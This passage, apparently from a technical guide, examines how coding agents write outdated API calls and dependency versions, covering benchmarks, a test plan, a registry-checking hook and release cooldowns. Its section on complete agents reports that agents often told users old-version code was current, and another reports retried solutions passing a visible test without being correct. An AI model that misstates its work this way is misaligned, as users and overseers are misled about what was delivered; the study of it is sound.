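| Task | Summed rate a year | Half-life | At release, from cutoff | At release, with lag | After a year, from cutoff | After a year, with lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 illustrative APIs | 1.0 | 8 months | 44% | 85% | 79% | 95% |
| 20 NumPy or SciPy APIs | 0.2 | 3.5 years | 11% | 32% | 27% | 44% |
| One use of the checkout action | 3.0 | 3 months | 83% | over 99% | 99% | over 99% |

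All three rows use GPT-5.4's dates. The last row is the least certain, because Wang and colleagues measured the version lag on Python libraries, and because a new major version of the action makes an old tag outdated without necessarily breaking it. Even so, the estimates differ enough to call for different precautions. An operator whose agent writes numerical code could reasonably keep a model for a year with modest checks, but an agent that writes workflow files needs to look up versions from its first day.

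### How well the assumptions hold

The formula assumes that breaks come one at a time, but maintainers tend to save them for major releases. Suppose a library's major releases arrive at random, once every two years on average, and each breaks a tenth of its APIs. Each API still breaks 0.05 times a year on average, but the chance that a task using 20 of these APIs meets at least one break within 23 months falls from 85% to 57%. When a release breaks any of the task's calls, it breaks about two of them at once.

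An average rate is also unreliable over short periods when releases come in clusters, as the checkout action's irregular releases do. An operator who knows the release dates can skip the formula and read the changelog of every release between the model's median version date and today.

The NumPy and SciPy counts also include deprecations, which often leave the old call working. If only 31.4% of changes caused an immediate failure, as in He and Xiao's sample of deprecated APIs, the 32% chance at release for a NumPy or SciPy task would fall to about 11%. More of the old calls would fail later, as maintainers removed them. To estimate failures rather than outdated code, the operator should multiply each rate by the share of changes that break the old call.

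A library's average rate may also be too high for the functions that agents write, if maintainers tend to leave popular functions alone. The evidence for this is mixed. The review by Chen and colleagues found no such pattern. In Cipollone and colleagues' samples, however, functions and classes that had been added, removed or altered made up about 15% of the PyTorch APIs that appear in public code, and about half of those drawn from the documentation. Neither share is exact, because the sampling kept all the changed APIs but only some of the stable ones. The changed APIs also include new functions, which people have had little time to use, and this may explain part of the difference.

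Tools can correct some of the errors caused by outdated knowledge, so a failed call may only add a few steps to the agent's work and leave no fault in the finished code. The formula does not account for this, because it estimates only how often the agent will need information that the model lacks.

### Comparison with measured accuracy

Liang and colleagues' experiment allows a rough check. They built programming tasks around 588 API changes in Rust's standard library and 15 popular crates. The text of a task does not name the API, but a correct solution has to use it, and a test program checks the result. In one comparison, 204 tasks rely on changes from July to October 2023, no later than the earliest cutoff among the five models tested. Another 220 rely on changes from September 2024 to January 2025, after all the cutoffs. The share of tasks that the models solved at the first attempt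 was:

| | Changes before the cutoff | Changes after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Without information about the API | 56.1% | 32.5% |
| With information about the API | 70.9% | 41.4% |

Every task in the second group depends on something that changed after the cutoff, so the chance of a change in the formula is 100%. Yet the models still solved a third of these tasks. Liang and colleagues suggest that the models inferred what a new function does from its name or from similar functions in their training data. The success rate was 42% lower than in the earlier group. If a change makes an otherwise correct answer wrong only 42% of the time, the 85% in the worked example becomes 55%.

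Even 42% may be too high, because the two groups contain different tasks. If missing knowledge causes the gap, supplying information about the API should narrow it, but with that information the gap widened from 23.6 points to 29.5. Liang and colleagues attribute this to models making better use of information about APIs they learned about in training. It is equally possible that the later tasks were harder. The models are also old, with training cutoffs between October 2023 and July 2024.

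A change before the cutoff can cause trouble too. In March 2024, Rust 1.77 added a safe way to treat the start of a list as an array of fixed size:

```rust
// older pattern: check the length, then cast a raw pointer
if v.len() >= 4 { let a = unsafe { &mut *(v.as_mut_ptr() as *mut [u8; 4]) }; }

// since Rust 1.77
let a = v.first_chunk_mut::<4>();
```

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a cutoff of April 2024, wrote the older kind of code. It used the new function once Liang and colleagues told it about the change. They say the function was available well before the cutoff, but by their own dates it had been available for only a month, so the model may have seen very few examples of it.

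Cipollone and colleagues examined this effect on a larger scale, grouping their 29 releases of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy by how long before or after each model's cutoff they came out. For models whose cutoff fell within the period covered by the releases, accuracy on altered APIs dropped by 4.8 points across the groups before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Accuracy on unchanged APIs stayed level. Both kinds of API came from the same releases, so nearness to the cutoff alone cannot explain the drop.

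GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provide a stronger test because all the releases came out before their cutoffs. They too were less accurate on altered APIs than on unchanged ones, and the gap grew towards the newest releases. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to how much code people had written for each version by the time of training. The same imbalance would explain the version lag. The cutoff may still matter, because most of the drop came after it.

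Knowledge of an API therefore thins out gradually, starting well before the cutoff. For a given set of rates, counting from the cutoff gives a low estimate of how out of date the model is, because it treats everything earlier as known. Adding the full version lag gives a high estimate, because it treats every change since the median version date as unknown, even though the model has seen some code for the versions in between. In the worked example, the two estimates are 44% and 85% on the day of release.

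## Testing whether an agent writes code for the current API

Release dates and rates of change only indicate how likely a task is to involve something the model hasn't learned. To find out what a particular agent will write, a team can give it tasks that depend on known changes and run the resulting code. Sharma and colleagues did this for the version numbers that agents choose. The tests below mostly concern the calls that agents write.

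### Building the test

Release notes are the best source of tasks, because they list each change with the version that introduced it. The test set should include removed functions, renamed arguments, deprecated calls that still work, and functions that now return something different. It also needs unchanged functions from the same libraries. If the agent fails just as often on those, outdated knowledge is probably not the cause of its failures.

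Test prompts should be worded the way a user would word them. A user asks for the area under a curve without mentioning `np.trapezoid`, and a prompt that names the function gives away the answer. Small differences in the request can also change the result. In *Ask in Russian, and Coding Agents Upgrade Your Library Less Than Half as Often* (2026), Valentina Koniukhova, who works on helping coding agents write better code, reports that the language of the request has such an effect. A team whose developers write in several languages should test more than one.

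The code already in a project also affects which API a model uses. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven older models on 145 pairs of a deprecated Python API and its replacement, such as PyTorch's `torch.lstsq` and `torch.linalg.lstsq`. The models wrote the next line of 28,125 functions from public code, each cut off just before a call to one of these APIs. When a model used either API of the pair, it chose the deprecated one in 25% to 38% of cases. But the rate was 70% to 90% where the original code had used the old API and 9% to 18% where it had used the new one, so the overall figure depends on how many functions of each kind were in the sample. Most completions used neither API, and the best-known model was GPT-3.5, so the percentages are only of historical interest. The effect of the surrounding code is still a reason to test an agent both on new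 projects and on ones that already contain old calls.

Next, the test needs a fixed environment, with set versions of both the language runtime and the libraries. Microsoft (2026) describes how an agent can run a command such as `npx create-some-app my-project` and get a project laid out as in 2020. When the command names no version, npm tries to install a release compatible with the installed version of Node.js, and it treats an old release with no stated requirements as compatible. The same agent could therefore get a different result on a test machine with a different Node.js version.

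Running the same task in two environments with different library versions shows how much the result depends on the version. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Le Hai et al., 2026) did this for 316 tasks. With identical prompts, the model Kimi-K2.5 solved 41.4% of them under newer versions and 31.5% under older ones. Testing only the newer versions would overestimate how well the model works for a project that has to stay on old ones.

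The agent should not see the tests that grade its work, since it might write code to fit them. They also have to catch outdated calls that still run. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, asked for a chart using version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn, and GPT-4o mini wrote:

```python
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)   # bw is deprecated in 0.13.0
```

The chart still appears, with a warning. This answer failed the test only because Misra and colleagues had written a check for the old argument.

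### Sorting the errors

An overall failure rate doesn't show what to fix. Cipollone and colleagues sort each wrong call by looking it up in a table of which functions existed in which version. For a project on NumPy 1.26 that needs the area under a curve, where `np.trapz(y, x)` is correct, the errors could be:

| Error | Example | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | `np.integrate(y, x)` | No version of NumPy has this function |
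| Wrong but real | `np.sum(y)` | The function exists in 1.26 but does something else |
| Anachronistic | `np.trapezoid(y, x)` | The function exists only from version 2.0 |

The same works for arguments, as with seaborn's `bw`. An invented function fails as soon as the program reaches it. A real but wrong function may run without raising an error, and a clearer task description may help. Anachronistic errors are the ones that point to confusion between versions.

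### LibEvoBench

Cipollone and colleagues' own benchmark, LibEvoBench, applies this method to the 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy that public projects pin most often. It compares stable APIs with evolving ones, which are the 33% to 71% that changed across these versions.

The benchmark has 124,426 items in three tasks. In API calling, the model fills in a missing call in real code. In API identification, it names a function from a description. In signature recall, it writes out a function's parameters for a given version. A program compares each answer with the correct name or parameters without running the code, so a different function that would also work counts as wrong.

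Cipollone and colleagues tested 13 models without tools. The strongest lost roughly 5 to 10 points on evolving APIs. GPT-5.4, for example, averaged 92.0 on stable APIs and 86.4 on evolving ones. GPT-5.1, an older model, fell from 83.8 to 71.6. The averages hide a large difference between tasks, as the detailed scores for GPT-5.5 show:

| Task | Library | Stable APIs | Evolving APIs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
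| API calling, with a description | PyTorch | 90.4 | 89.0 | 1.4 |
| | NumPy | 88.0 | 83.6 | 4.4 |
| | SciPy | 95.4 | 90.1 | 5.3 |
| API identification | PyTorch | 92.3 | 84.3 | 8.0 |
| | NumPy | 92.2 | 87.2 | 5.0 |
| | SciPy | 89.3 | 87.7 | 1.6 |
| Signature recall | PyTorch | 95.7 | 86.1 | 9.6 |
| | NumPy | 92.5 | 88.4 | 4.1 |
| | SciPy | 99.0 | 80.1 | 18.9 |

The average gap is 3.7 points for API calling and 10.9 for signature recall. API calling is closer to an agent's work, because an agent writes calls and can print any signature it needs from the installed library. For a strong model, the gap on that task is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

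To rank the models, Cipollone and colleagues combine these results into one score:

score = H − ½ × (spread of the evolving scores across versions) − ½ × (share of anachronistic errors)

H is the harmonic mean of the stable and evolving scores, which lies closer to the lower of the two, so a model can't make up for poor results on evolving APIs with excellent ones on stable APIs. For GPT-5.4, H is about 89.1, and subtracting the two deductions of 2.0 and 1.0 gives 86.1. The published score is 86.0 because Cipollone and colleagues calculate the score for each library and task before averaging. GPT-5.5 comes second with 85.1, mainly because its results vary more between versions.

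### Naming the version and describing the function

The API-calling task first gave the models only the code, then added a description of the missing function, and then added the required library version. The description raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the version did not improve accuracy further overall.

Cipollone and colleagues attribute the gain of 10 to 20 points to documentation, but the models received only a summary of at most 600 characters, with the function's name and any mention of versions removed. The summary helped the models work out which function the code needed, but it contained nothing about what had changed. The gain therefore isn't evidence that documentation corrects outdated calls.

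The finding about version numbers also needs some qualification, because naming the version added 1.7 to 2.8 points on PyTorch's evolving APIs when Cipollone and colleagues let three models reason before answering. Le-Anh and colleagues found that giving the library's name and version changed results by −0.7 to +3.8 points. So a version number in the prompt helps a little at best, presumably because the model must already know what that version contains.

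In Le-Anh and colleagues' experiment, source code from the installed library helped more than official documentation. On the older versions, source code raised Kimi-K2.5's success rate from 31.5% to 37.7%, while documentation raised it to 35.6%. On the newer versions, source code raised the rate by five percentage points, while documentation lowered it slightly. An agent with terminal access can read that source code without any special retrieval system.

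### Whether an agent would look it up

Cipollone and colleagues argue that what a model remembers, which LibEvoBench tests, matters even when agents have tools, because an agent writing hundreds of calls in a single pass looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge. An outdated call that still runs does not reveal that gap.

In a partial test of this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a web-search tool for 16,444 of the PyTorch items. It never used the tool, although every prompt named the library version and the model could reason first. But the setting discouraged searching, because the instructions told the model to output only the missing code and it had no way to run anything. An agent with a whole task to finish has more reason to search.

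Noticing a gap may not be enough either. Microsoft reports that when the prompt in the SharePoint test named the new tool, the agent treated the name as imprecise wording by the user. The agent had a sign that something might have changed but relied on its training instead, so the reply overstates how well the agent handles such signs.

Whether an outdated or mistaken call produces an error message depends on the kind of error. Among GPT-5.5's errors on evolving APIs in real code, about 40% in PyTorch were calls to invented functions, which fail when the program runs, compared with below 10% in NumPy and SciPy. Most of the other errors were calls to real functions that the program could find, which may or may not produce an error message. LibEvoBench doesn't measure how often they do, because it doesn't run the code.

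### When the agent can run its code

GitChameleon 2.0 tests models by running the code they write. Its 328 problems cover documented changes in 26 Python libraries, in versions released from 2014 to 2023. Most of the models had seen these versions in training, so the benchmark measures whether a model can write for a specified version, and provides little evidence about releases after a model's training cutoff. Each problem has hidden tests that determine the score and a visible test whose error message can be returned to the model.

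Without tools, the leading models of 2025 solved 48% to 51% of the problems. In the version published in July 2026, Misra and colleagues (2026) added a score of 55.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best without tools, and 43.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Neither version of the benchmark's results includes a model from the second half of 2026, so today's best models may do considerably better. The comparisons between set-ups are more useful now than the scores themselves:

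| What was added | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the visible test's error message | GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 63.4% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| Retrieved documentation | GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% |
| Running code, for an agent that could already search the web | GPT-4o | 23.9% | 33.2% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.7% | 55.3% |
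| Claude Code, with terminal and internet access | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 48.8% |

Agents benefited most from the error messages they got by running their code. The ability to run code improved results in eight of the nine combinations of model and search tool that Misra and colleagues tried. Search alone was of little use, and GPT-4o scored much higher with no tools (49.1%) than as an agent that could only search. Tests without tools therefore overstate the danger of a removed function or renamed argument for an agent that runs its code against the right library version.

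The last row shows that access to tools doesn't guarantee the improvement seen in the other rows. Claude Code could run commands and search, yet it scored no better than its model did alone. Perhaps it seldom checked its answers, or checked them without first installing the required version.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result with documentation, 59.4%. Better retrieval could raise that score, because the system found only about half of the relevant documents.

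Retrying also made the visible test a poorer guide to the hidden ones. GPT-4.1 initially scored 49.1% on the visible test and 48.5% on the hidden tests. After the retry, it scored 76.8% and 63.4%. The gap grew for every model in the comparison. Some of the new solutions passed the visible test without being correct.

### Changes that cause no error

An error message can't help when the call succeeds and only the result has changed. Python 3.12, for instance, adds decimal numbers more accurately than earlier versions:

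```python
sum([0.5, 0.25])   # 0.75 in Python 3.9 and 3.12
sum([0.1] * 10)    # 0.9999999999999999 in 3.9, 1.0 in 3.12
```

A program that compares new totals with stored ones may now find differences, but a test that uses only the first line will pass.

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ordinary checks miss such problems. It used 73 tasks based on 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database SQLite. In each task, a program had to keep meeting the same requirement after an upgrade. The researchers built the possible repairs from fixed pieces of code and ran all of them. Checks on typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, chosen from the release note to expose the change, reduced this to 6.5%, and the checks still rejected only about 1% of correct repairs.

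These are shares of all possible wrong repairs, which may differ from the mistakes that models make. In another experiment, models wrote whole programs. Among the wrong programs that ran without an error on the typical input, the extra input cut the share accepted from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. GPT-5.6-luna, a stronger model, made few mistakes, but they were harder to catch, and the share accepted fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%.

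Cipollone and colleagues' reply therefore holds best for changes of this kind and for deprecated calls whose warnings nobody reads. Giving an agent a terminal helps little in these cases unless a test checks for the change.

### A test of complete agents

In *Coding Agents Keep Installing the Old Version of Your Library* (2026), Koniukhova gave three complete agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini) ordinary jobs with 20 libraries that had changed that year, such as adding "the current" version to a small project or upgrading an app. The prompts did not point to the documentation. A hidden program graded the code, and a log recorded everything the agents opened. The study included 34 different checks and 433 graded runs.

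For 11 of the libraries, an agent could end up on the wrong version. When asked to use the current version, agents did so in 32 of 66 runs. They succeeded in all six runs for Video.js and docx-editor and in none for Hedera and LadybugDB. In most of the failures across the whole test, the code ran without trouble on the old version and the agent told the user it was current. This is the best direct support for Cipollone and colleagues' argument, because these agents had tools and a realistic task.

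The figure of 32 in 66 is not a general failure rate, because it leaves out the nine libraries for which the installer fetched the new version anyway. For some of the others, the registry still labelled the old package as the latest, so even an agent that looked up the version could get it wrong because of the registry entry rather than the model's knowledge.

The effective sample size is also closer to 11, the number of libraries, than to 66, the number of runs, because each agent had only two runs per library and results differed greatly between libraries. Treating each library as one observation gives a plausible range of roughly 26% to 71% for the average success rate. The test comes from a post by a single author, Koniukhova. The post is labelled as AI-assisted, and her work gives her an interest in the problem. She reports that in 31 of the 34 checks the agents got something wrong that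 the library could fix, but other people might judge this differently.

### A small test plan

A team can build a useful test in a few days from its own dependencies. The numbers below are a starting point.

1. Read the release notes of the libraries the agent uses most, going back to the median release date of the versions it writes. Choose 12 changes: four that make the old call fail, four that leave it working but deprecated, and four that alter the result. Add four APIs that haven't changed.
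2. Write each task as a user would, without the name of the API. Set some in an empty project and some in a project with old code. In a few, let the manifest pin an old version, so that the old call is the right answer.
3. Fix the versions of the library and the language runtime, and use the same harness, tools and instruction files as in daily work.
4. Write hidden tests with a typical input and one taken from the release note to expose the change. A model can draft the second kind. In Chen, Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, up to three inputs by GPT-5.6-luna did nearly as well as one by the authors.
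5. Check the tests themselves. A correct solution should pass and the outdated one should fail.
6. Run each task three times in a fresh session, and keep the log.
7. Sort the failures by type. Note whether the agent saw an error, whether it looked anything up, and whether it told the user that the code was current.

This hidden test is for the request "write a function `area(x, y)` that returns the area under a curve", in a project on NumPy 2.0:

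```python
import warnings
from solution import area

def test_area():
    with warnings.catch_warnings():
        warnings.simplefilter("error", DeprecationWarning)
        warnings.simplefilter("error", FutureWarning)
        assert abs(area([0, 1, 3], [0, 1, 3]) - 4.5) < 1e-9
```

In NumPy 2.0, `np.trapz` still returns the right number but issues a deprecation warning, which this test turns into a failure. The second filter covers some libraries, such as seaborn, that use a different category of warning. The points are unevenly spaced to catch code that ignores `x`. A solution that calculates the area by hand passes, as it should.

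Testing an agent on twelve changed APIs is enough to detect a serious problem but not to measure a small one. If the agent fails on a quarter of such changes, the chance that it succeeds on all 12 independent tasks is 0.75¹², or about 3%. If it fails on a tenth, the chance is 28%. Repeating a task shows whether the agent is consistent on it, but the team usually learns more by adding another library. The team can reuse the same tasks to keep checking the agent after deployment, as long as someone replaces those whose answers have gone out of date.

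## Stopping agents from choosing old dependency versions

An agent that adds a dependency can write the version number from memory or look it up in the package registry, and the evidence strongly favours looking it up.

### Versions written from memory

The ten models that Wang and colleagues tested had no tools, so they wrote every version number from memory. The benchmark, called PinTrace, has 1,000 tasks and covers 267 Python libraries. In the main test, the models gave each version in a comment:

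```python
import requests   # version==2.31.0
```

The models favoured a few popular releases. For requests, a library for fetching web pages, 75% of the version numbers were 2.31.0, although the library has had more than 50 releases. Version lags ranged from 9 to 31 months. About 11% of the versions did not exist. For example, several models wrote `opencv-python==4.8.0`, but the real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74. An installer rejects such a version immediately, so it is less dangerous than an old version that installs without trouble.

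Many of the old versions had known security flaws. Across models, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks included at least one version with a CVE, and most of the vulnerable versions had a CVE rated high or critical. Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of these CVEs were public before its training cutoff, so more recent training data alone would not have prevented the problem. PinTrace includes only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, so the rate for ordinary code is probably lower.

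Wang and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was a sentence in the prompt telling the model to avoid versions with known CVEs. The other was a list of safe versions for the libraries in the task. The share of tasks with a vulnerable version changed as follows:

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.2% | 50.5% | 54.0% |
| With advice to avoid CVEs | 44.0% | 54.8% | 54.6% |
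| With a safe version supplied | 10.9% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

The advice barely helped any of the ten models, presumably because a model can't reliably recall which versions have which flaws. The list worked much better, but some risk remained because every release of about 9% of the libraries had a CVE and the models also used libraries that weren't on the list. The safe versions came from the same vulnerability database used to grade the answers, so the experiment mainly shows that models use the versions they are given.

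Supplying the versions also made more of Claude Sonnet 4.6's code run. On a separate set of tasks with tests, it passed 7% with the versions it chose and 46% with the supplied ones. Many old releases failed to install because they need a module that Python 3.12 no longer includes. GPT-5.4, whose own choices mostly did install, gained nothing from the supplied versions.

### Choices the models did not make

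The most common vulnerable version in PinTrace's results is Django 6.0.1, which appears 400 times across all ten models. Django is a framework for building websites, and version 6.0.1 came out in January 2026. Nine of the ten models have a training cutoff of August 2025 or earlier, so they could not have learned about this version in training.

The number comes from Wang and colleagues' rule of recording the latest release as of February 2026 whenever a model gave no version. An installer would have fetched roughly that release at the time, so the rule makes sense as a measure of what users would get, but the model didn't choose that version.

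The rule affects some results far more than others. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of the libraries in the main test, so its 46.2% rate mostly reflects its own choices. Qwen3-30B has the lowest rate of the ten models, 36.7%, but it gave a version for only 27% of libraries, so its rate may reflect the latest releases of February 2026 more than the model's own choices.

In a second test, the models wrote a `requirements.txt` file. GPT-5.4 gave versions for about 6% of the libraries, yet 22% counted as vulnerable, so at least two thirds of the vulnerable results must have come from the counting rule. The claim that models choose vulnerable versions from memory still holds for the models that gave versions for nearly all their libraries, but the full range of 36.7% to 55.7% is less reliable.

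### Agents that can ask the registry

Wang and colleagues make no claims about agents, which can look a version up. Sharma and colleagues tested two of them on 60 tasks, ten for each of six ecosystems. Each task asked for a feature that would normally need a popular package, such as heavy numerical computing, but didn't mention a dependency. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 5.5, and another harness, OpenCode, ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent attempted every task three times. Leaving out the runs in which the agent didn't use the package, these are the runs with an outdated version:

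| Ecosystem | Usual source of the version | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | Memory | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | Registry query or memory | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | `cargo add` | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | `go get` | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI (Python) | `uv add` or an open range | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | `npm install` | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
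| All | | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

Without GitHub Actions, the overall rates fall to about 10% and 22%. The overall rates depend heavily on giving each ecosystem ten tasks, so the rows for the ecosystems an agent works in are more useful to its operator. The counts also include old versions that the agents chose deliberately for compatibility.

Package-manager commands explain most of the differences between the rows. Compare two ways of adding a Rust library:

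```bash
cargo add serde                       # the tool finds the current version
echo 'serde = "1.0"' >> Cargo.toml    # the model supplies the version
```

With the first command, the model needs to recall only the package's name, which rarely changes. The tool looks up the version in the registry and writes it into the manifest. The outdated Cargo versions came from runs where the agents typed the version number themselves.

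GitHub Actions has no such command, so the agents relied on memory. For Java, Opus 5.5 queried the registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, while DeepSeek did in 14. DeepSeek's queries were mostly for one framework, and it wrote the other versions from memory.

KTH's CHAINS project (2026), the Swedish research project behind the study, had seen a similar pattern in a smaller trial in July. It gave Claude Code 20 small tasks and found outdated exact pins in nine, five of them in Java. In three others, the agent ran `npm install` and got the current release. In the remaining eight it wrote a range of versions, which can also be out of date:

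```text
react   ^18.3.1     allows only version 18; the latest was 19.2.8
pandas  >=2.2,<3    excludes the latest, 3.0.5
```

Three of the nine outdated pins were in Python `requirements.txt` files, but the later study found no outdated Python versions. The agents in that study mostly used `uv add`, so an agent that writes Python manifests by hand may still do worse than the results in the table.

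### A hook that checks each version

An instruction to use package-manager commands may be enough for Cargo or npm, but the agent can ignore it, and it does nothing for GitHub Actions. Sharma and colleagues' YUL is a hook that enforces the rule for all six ecosystems. It works as follows:

1. The agent prepares to write a manifest, or to run an install command that names a version.
2. The harness holds the action and passes it to the hook.
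3. The hook extracts each dependency and asks the registry for its latest stable release.
4. It accepts a pin on that release or a range that allows it. It blocks older pins, ranges that exclude the latest release, and packages that the registry doesn't have.
5. If the hook blocks the action, the harness returns the hook's message to the model, including the version to use.
6. The model tries again, and the hook checks the new attempt in the same way.

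A Python manifest with three faults would get these answers:

```text
numpy==1.26.4     blocked: use 2.5.4
pandas<3          blocked: use >=3.0.6,<4.0.0
numpyfast==0.3    blocked: no such package, choose a real one
```

The third check is also a security measure. Models sometimes invent plausible package names, and an attacker can publish malicious code under one of those names.

For GitHub Actions, the hook gives the commit hash of the latest release, shortened here:

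```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@3d3c42e...   # v7.0.1
```

With the hook installed, Opus 5.5 tried to write an outdated version in 42 runs and ended on the latest release in 39 of them (93%). DeepSeek tried to write one in 54 runs and ended on the latest release in 52 (96%). In two of Opus's three failures, it had put the version in a part of the Cargo manifest that the hook didn't read. In the third, it kept an old version for compatibility. In both of DeepSeek's failures, it mistook the hook's message for an attack.

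That last case is arguably not a failure. The hook can't distinguish a deliberate old pin from an outdated one, and for a project that has to stay on NumPy 1.26, its advice to use 2.5.4 would be wrong. A team that uses such a hook needs a list of exceptions, with a reason for each. The version of the hook that the CHAINS project tried in July ignored existing dependencies unless the agent changed them, which avoids some unwanted upgrades.

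The 93% and 96% figures count runs that reached the latest release, whether or not the finished code worked with it. The hook also can't read every manifest. One DeepSeek run built its dependency list with Python code in a `setup.py` file, so the hook would have had to run that code to get the list. Files in a fixed format, such as `pyproject.toml`, avoid this problem.

### Agents' choices in real projects

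*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with an already public vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed release already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices.

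These rates are far lower than PinTrace's, where 33% to 46% of the library versions in the main test were vulnerable. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies counted. PinTrace left out libraries without a recorded vulnerability and counted every CVE known in February 2026, while Singla and colleagues counted only flaws that were public when the pull request opened. The agents they studied also worked in existing projects and could use tools.

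Singla and colleagues offer the comparison with people only as context, and it is weaker than it looks. By their counts, the human pull requests contained almost ten dependency changes each, and the agents' fewer than two. People may therefore have made more of the bulk updates that bring a project to patched versions, which could explain why their changes removed 1,316 more vulnerabilities than they introduced, while the agents' changes introduced 98 more than they removed.

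The agents' vulnerable choices were harder to repair. Reaching a fixed release required a new major version in 37% of cases, compared with 13% for people. Wang and colleagues report that for 95% of the vulnerable versions in PinTrace, no release with the same major number was free of CVEs. They looked for a release with no known flaws, whereas Singla and colleagues looked for the first release that fixed the flaw in question. Singla and colleagues' measure is more useful for a team deciding whether a small upgrade will remove a particular flaw.

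Agents may not often have to choose a dependency version. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests added a new dependency. The agents specified a version for 75% of the dependencies they added.

But the 1.3% is probably too low. Twist and Zhang counted 2,128 added dependencies, while Singla and colleagues' percentages imply about 24,000 additions by agents in the same collection of pull requests. Twist and Zhang covered four languages and Singla and colleagues covered seven ecosystems, but those four languages include about 80% of the agent pull requests, so the narrower coverage can't easily explain a tenfold gap. The two studies probably differ in how their programs read the manifests. The pull requests in both studies date from November 2025 or earlier, so current agents may behave differently.

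### A lookup that returns an old release

A command that consults the registry can still install an old version. Microsoft's *Your agent just scaffolded a project from 2020* (2026) describes an agent that used `npx`, a tool that downloads and runs npm packages, to set up a SharePoint Framework project. The latest release was 1.23.0, but `npx` ran 1.11.0, from July 2020, without warning. The agent had the latest version number in its context but carried on because the command had succeeded.

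The cause was the version of Node.js on the machine, which the newer releases didn't support. For a package with similar limits, npm's search on Node 24 could go like this:

```text
v2.0.0   requires Node >=22.14 and <23   skipped
v1.9.0   requires Node <23               skipped
v1.3.0   states no requirement           installed
```

Most popular packages set only a minimum version of Node.js, so their latest release installs normally. The problem mainly affects tools whose makers certify particular Node versions, as is common in large companies. A hook that allows commands that don't specify a version, as YUL does, would probably miss this problem.

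The agent should find the latest version and name it in the install command, as in `npx some-package@2.0.0`. It should also compare the version in the generated `package.json` with the one it meant to install. If they differ, the likely cause is the machine's Node version. A `.nvmrc` file in the project can specify which Node version a version manager should use.

### Why the latest release can be the wrong choice

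Attackers sometimes publish malicious code as an ordinary new release. On 31 March 2026, they used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of axios, a popular library for web requests. Those versions pulled in another package, which installed a program that gave the attackers remote access to the machine. An agent told always to take the latest release could have installed and run the malicious code within minutes of its release. A hook like YUL would make this more likely by blocking the older, safe release.

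A non-malicious release can also break a project. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Spotify reported in September 2026, in which an automated upgrade passed the existing safety checks but failed after deployment and affected users.

A cooldown reduces the first risk by blocking a release until it has been public for a set number of days, which gives security scanners and other users time to find malicious code. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates. Of these, 135 set a cooldown between July 2025, when the feature became available, and the end of April 2026. Where the reason was clear, it was nearly always security. In 43 cases, a warning from a security checker had prompted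 the change.

Seven days was the most common general delay, used in 64% of settings. GitHub later made three days the default for ordinary Dependabot updates. Tanaka and colleagues note that their study doesn't show either period to be the best, since they didn't measure how many attacks a given delay would stop. But even a seven-day delay makes software only slightly more outdated, compared with the median delay of 278 days that Datadog found at companies.

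Dependabot's cooldown setting delays only the updates that Dependabot proposes, so an agent that runs `npm install` bypasses it. The package manager therefore needs its own cooldown, which npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv all offer. GitHub Actions has no package manager, so a hook would have to apply the delay there.

A cooldown can fail silently. One repository in Tanaka and colleagues' data had the line `default: 4` where Dependabot requires `default-days: 4`, so no updates were delayed. *One Small Bug* (Nesbitt, 2026), a satire with links to real incidents, mentions several other failures. Old versions of pnpm ignore the setting because they don't support it, and Renovate, another update tool, used to skip the delay when someone requested a rebuild of a pull request. The surest check is to request a package released the day before and see whether the installer blocks it.

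### Combining a cooldown with urgent fixes

The same delay can hold back a fix for a dangerous flaw. Dependabot avoids this by sending security updates immediately and delaying only the others. A team can also exempt certain packages from the delay, as in five of the 251 settings that Tanaka and colleagues examined. One of the five exempted security-critical libraries, such as cryptographic packages, because they need patches quickly.

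Exempting a whole package removes the protection from all its future releases. It is safer to exempt just the release with the fix, as pnpm allows:

```yaml
# pnpm-workspace.yaml
minimumReleaseAge: 10080          # in minutes, so seven days
minimumReleaseAgeExclude:
  - some-library@2.4.1            # fixes a published vulnerability
```

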